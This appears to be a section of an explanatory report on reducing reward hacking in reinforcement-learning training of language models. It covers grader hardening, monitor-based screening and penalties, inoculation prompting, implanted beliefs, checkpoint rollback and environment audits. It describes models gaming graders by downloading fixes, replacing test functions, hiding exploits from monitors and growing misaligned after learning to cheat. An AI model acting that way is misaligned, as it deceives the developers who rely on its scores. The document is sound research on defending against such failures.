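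Blocking one exploit often led models to cheat in another way. After Zarov and colleagues removed the correct fixes from the history of some code repositories, the model downloaded the fixes from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. Developers therefore have to try to exploit the grader again after each repair.

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, automated this process. They first moved the grader into a separate sandbox and copied in only the files that the agent was supposed to produce. One model then read the grader's code and looked for exploits, and another patched whatever it found. Each patch had to pass a review, accept known good solutions and let a fresh model solve the task honestly. The attacking and repairing model was GPT-5.6-Luna, which is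 weaker than the Claude Opus 5 model that later tested the result. On 102 command-line tasks, Opus 5 had these success rates:

| State of the grader | Honest attempts | Attacks without hints | Attacks with the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate sandbox only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| After repeated attack and repair | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| Same, without checking the patches | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

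Separating the grader accounted for much of the protection against attackers who couldn't read its code. Repeated repair helped more against attackers who could, but those attackers still succeeded most of the time. Zeng and colleagues haven't yet tested whether a policy trained with the repaired graders hacks less.

The last row shows why developers need to check repairs. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) found that 61.9% of the tests a language model wrote to block exploits also rejected the correct fix. A language model then judged whether the new tests worked. Rajan could check 61 of its favorable verdicts by running the code, and 30 of them were wrong.

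A repair can make cheating more attractive if it also makes the grader reject more right answers. In the earlier example, an exploit that passed 60% of the time beat honest work whenever the policy's chance of being right, p, was below 65%. Suppose a repair halves the exploit's pass rate to 30% but raises the share of right answers that the grader rejects from 10% to 60%. If the grader still passes 5% of wrong answers, honest work passes with probability 0.05 + 0.35p, so the exploit beats honest work whenever p is below 71%.

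Careful repair takes a lot of work. Rajan reports that the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a set of coding tasks, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, or about 50 minutes each. A single round of attacks on 100 tasks from the repaired version still found exploits in 23.

### Discarding or penalizing exploits

If some exploits remain, developers can monitor attempts during training. When the monitor flags one, they can either discard it, which is called *screening*, or reduce its reward. Suppose that one of eight attempts succeeds honestly, one cheats and six fail. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, GRPO gives these advantages:

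| Treatment of the exploit | Honest success | Exploit | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Discard it | +2.45 | not used | −0.41 |
| Penalize it by 1, so it earns 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Penalize it by 2, so it earns −1 | +2.00 | −2.00 | 0 |

An open benchmark from December 2025 compared screening with a penalty on LeetCode problems, where Qwen3-4B could pass by replacing the function that tested its code. The model did this in 0.09% of attempts before training and about 79% after training without a monitor. Screening stops this exploit from being reinforced, while a penalty makes the model less likely to use it.

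With a monitor that was always right, penalties kept the rate near 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. Models trained with either method solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. The slight rise under screening probably came from attempts that replaced the test function but contained a correct solution. The monitor didn't count those as exploits, so training continued to reinforce replacing the test function.

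Less accurate monitors gave worse and more variable results. When the researchers reversed 10% of the perfect monitor's decisions, one of three runs with penalties still learned to cheat, and the average rate was 15%. The penalty was too small. A correct, well-formatted solution earned 3.5, a wrong one earned 0.5, and the penalty was 3. An exploit therefore earned 0.5 when the monitor caught it and 3.5 when it didn't, or on average

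0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

This was still more than an honest wrong answer earned. A penalty above 3.33 would have removed the advantage, but a larger penalty also does more harm when the monitor flags honest work.

A language model used as the monitor was right only about half the time during training. It caught most exploits but also flagged a lot of honest work. Penalties based on its decisions still gave some protection, but the model being trained learned to cheat in two of three runs with screening. Both methods substantially reduced how much the model learned about programming. With equally accurate monitors, screening reduced coding performance slightly less than penalties did, by about 2.3%. Heavy screening is also risky because the few exploits that get through make up a larger share of what remains.

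A developer with an accurate monitor should probably use penalties, while one whose monitor often flags honest work has to weigh the loss of skill against the risk of cheating. The benchmark used only three runs per method and one small model, so it can't show exactly how accurate a monitor must be for penalties to be the better choice. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* adds a medical environment that partly rewards sycophancy. Its best methods matched the performance of training without a loophole and didn't significantly increase hacking.

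Penalizing the visible signs of an exploit can also teach a model to hide the exploit instead of giving it up.

### Changing the training prompt

*Inoculation prompting* is meant to limit the damage from exploits that developers fail to prevent. During training, developers tell the model that an exploit is allowed, or even ask for it, and then leave the instruction out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking a model to hard-code a solution so that it passes the tests. In a separate paper with the same main title, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues found that models trained this way showed the unwanted trait much less once the instruction was gone. A general prompt that called the model a malicious, evil assistant almost completely prevented emergent misalignment from three narrow sets of training examples.

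One explanation for why asking for bad behavior can make a model better is that the request changes what the behavior implies about the model. The forum post *Maybe we should pretrain on synthetic data about good-but-reward-hacking AIs* describes training as evidence about what kind of AI the model is. Good AIs in the model's earlier training data don't cheat, so cheating is evidence that the model isn't good. If the prompt allows the exploit, using it is just following instructions. A simpler explanation is that the model learns to cheat when the prompt asks for it, and training has less effect on its behavior under other prompts.

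Inoculation is better at stopping the spread of bad behavior than at stopping the exploit itself. In the LeetCode benchmark, some inoculated models rarely cheated after training, but others cheated almost as much as models trained without inoculation. The prompt that protected best also reduced coding performance most. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, a forum post from January 2026, suggests that inoculation may be no better than other methods when developers have only a general idea of what they want to prevent.

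*Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind "contextual triggers". Developers should therefore test an inoculated model on both ordinary prompts and prompts that resemble the training prompts.

### Why implanted beliefs didn't help

An inoculation prompt works only if the developer controls the later training. It can also speed up cheating by drawing the model's attention to exploits. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) asked whether they could instead teach a model beforehand that reward hacking was acceptable.

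The researchers built an open environment from 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, and their prompt gave the model hints about how to cheat. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO, with five runs per condition. They scored misalignment by averaging ten measures. Eight came from conversations with an automated auditor, and two tested whether the model would disrupt a monitor or frame a colleague.

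Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned. An inoculation prompt prevented this almost entirely, although the models still cheated in training. Closing the loopholes also worked. MacDiarmid and colleagues got a similar result for inoculation with Claude, but Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in their open models. Misalignment was weaker in many of those models, so there may have been less for inoculation to prevent.

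Jose and Stastny then trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents before RL. The documents presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix faults. One retold the story of the CoastRunners boat as the start of a successful approach to building trustworthy AI.

The documents seemed to work, since the model described reward hacking in positive terms, applied this view to related questions, defended it in debates and judged its own exploits more favorably. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than the models without the documents. The four runs with the documents scored from 0.37 to 0.55, while the five without them scored from 0.25 to 0.36. If the documents made no difference, the four runs with them would have the four highest scores less than 1% of the time, because there are 126 ways to choose four runs out of nine.

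Some of the misalignment came from the documents themselves, which had already raised the score on the monitor test before RL. The difference between the two groups remained when the researchers excluded that test. The documents also made the model learn to cheat faster, but this probably doesn't explain the result, because both groups ended up cheating nearly 100% of the time.

Jose and Stastny wrote another set of documents to test whether documents could affect later learning at all. These linked reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that an action's results determine whether it is right. A model trained on them gave more consequentialist answers after it learned to cheat in RL. Models that had only the documents or only the RL changed much less.

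Jose and Stastny conclude that training on documents can create a new association but does not easily override an old one. Llama had presumably learned to connect cheating with bad behavior from a vast amount of text, and 200 million tokens of documents may have been too few to break that link. The documents may even have strengthened it by discussing reward hacking at such length. This explanation is tentative because the experiment used one model and one environment, and the two sets of documents differed in other ways besides whether the association was new. The results more firmly support the practical warning that a model can endorse the right belief when asked and still generalize badly from later training.

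### Adding alignment training

Developers can also train a model directly on good behavior. Anthropic found that adding alignment training environments could substantially reduce reward hacking and reward seeking. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents design such training for ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced all ten while largely preserving general ability.

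The effect may not last through more RL. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* acknowledges that the team didn't test this. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a related experiment, in which researchers trained a model on 230,000 documents where AIs chose the aligned action. According to Jose and Stastny, the model scored better in situations similar to those in the documents, but the improvement disappeared in more realistic situations or after reasoning training. It therefore seems safer to repair the faulty environments and to include alignment training throughout RL, rather than only once at the start.

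*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) likewise recommends a combination of measures, advising labs to attack their own environments, monitor training transcripts and use general methods such as inoculation prompting to limit the harm from exploits that get through.

### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

If a model has already learned a bad habit, developers can go back to a checkpoint from before it appeared. They lose the training done since then, so they lose less if they notice the problem early. Anthropic didn't detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack rewards until late in training.

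In February 2026, Anthropic undid three days of RL on Claude Mythos Preview because the model was adding too many caveats and writing notes to a "reviewer" that the prompt hadn't mentioned. The model had learned to write these notes in environments whose prompts did mention a reviewer. Anthropic also changed the environments before resuming training. Otherwise, the same rewards could have taught the model the same habits again.

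By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than people could fix or filter out the faults in them. Automated review covered every environment before and during training, but a person had to decide what to do about each flag. The company had also found several misconfigurations in its training software, caused by messy code that had accumulated over time.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the software and the review process, and the people responsible for each environment tested and fixed it. Rewards and environments now had to follow an agreed specification. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems that ranged from reward hacking to broken tasks. It put them back only after fixing and recertifying them.

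Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed valid flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. It is now tightening the rules for dismissing a flag. After that summer's security incidents, the company also paused higher-risk RL environments on pre-release models for several weeks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI had temporarily halted some RL too. By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed most of its RL, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review.

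Anthropic suspects that its quality control prevented worse incidents. The 80-environment experiment makes this plausible, but nobody has compared otherwise identical training runs with and without the freeze.

### How faults survive an audit

Anthropic hasn't published how many faults its monitors missed or its reviewers dismissed. To see how such errors add up, suppose a developer has 1,000 environments, of which 100 are faulty. A monitor flags 80 of the faulty environments and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900. Reviewers correctly clear all 45 false alarms, but they also dismiss 8 of the 80 correct flags. Together, the monitor and the reviewers miss 28 of the 100 faulty environments.

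The monitor flags 125 environments, or 12.5% of the total, although only 10% are faulty. Reviewers dismiss eight of the 80 true flags, and the developer fixes the other 72 environments. That leaves 28 faulty environments, made up of the 20 that the monitor missed and the eight whose flags reviewers dismissed. The next table shows how this number would change under other assumptions.

| Change to the example | Faulty environments left |
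|---|---|
| None | 28 |
| Reviewers dismiss no true flags | 20 |
| The monitor catches 90 faults | 19 |
| Both improvements | 10 |
| One repair in ten fails | about 35 |

More than a third of the flags in this example are false alarms, so a reviewer could easily start dismissing flags out of habit. Making the monitor more precise might therefore help reviewers catch more real faults, even if the monitor finds no more of them. A second pass with the same monitor might not help much, since it would probably miss many of the 20 environments it missed the first time.

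Although only 2.8% of the 1,000 environments are still faulty, about 95% of training steps would include at least one faulty environment if each step drew 100 at random. Developers therefore need to keep checking the model's attempts during training, especially as it gets better at finding exploits that the first audit missed.
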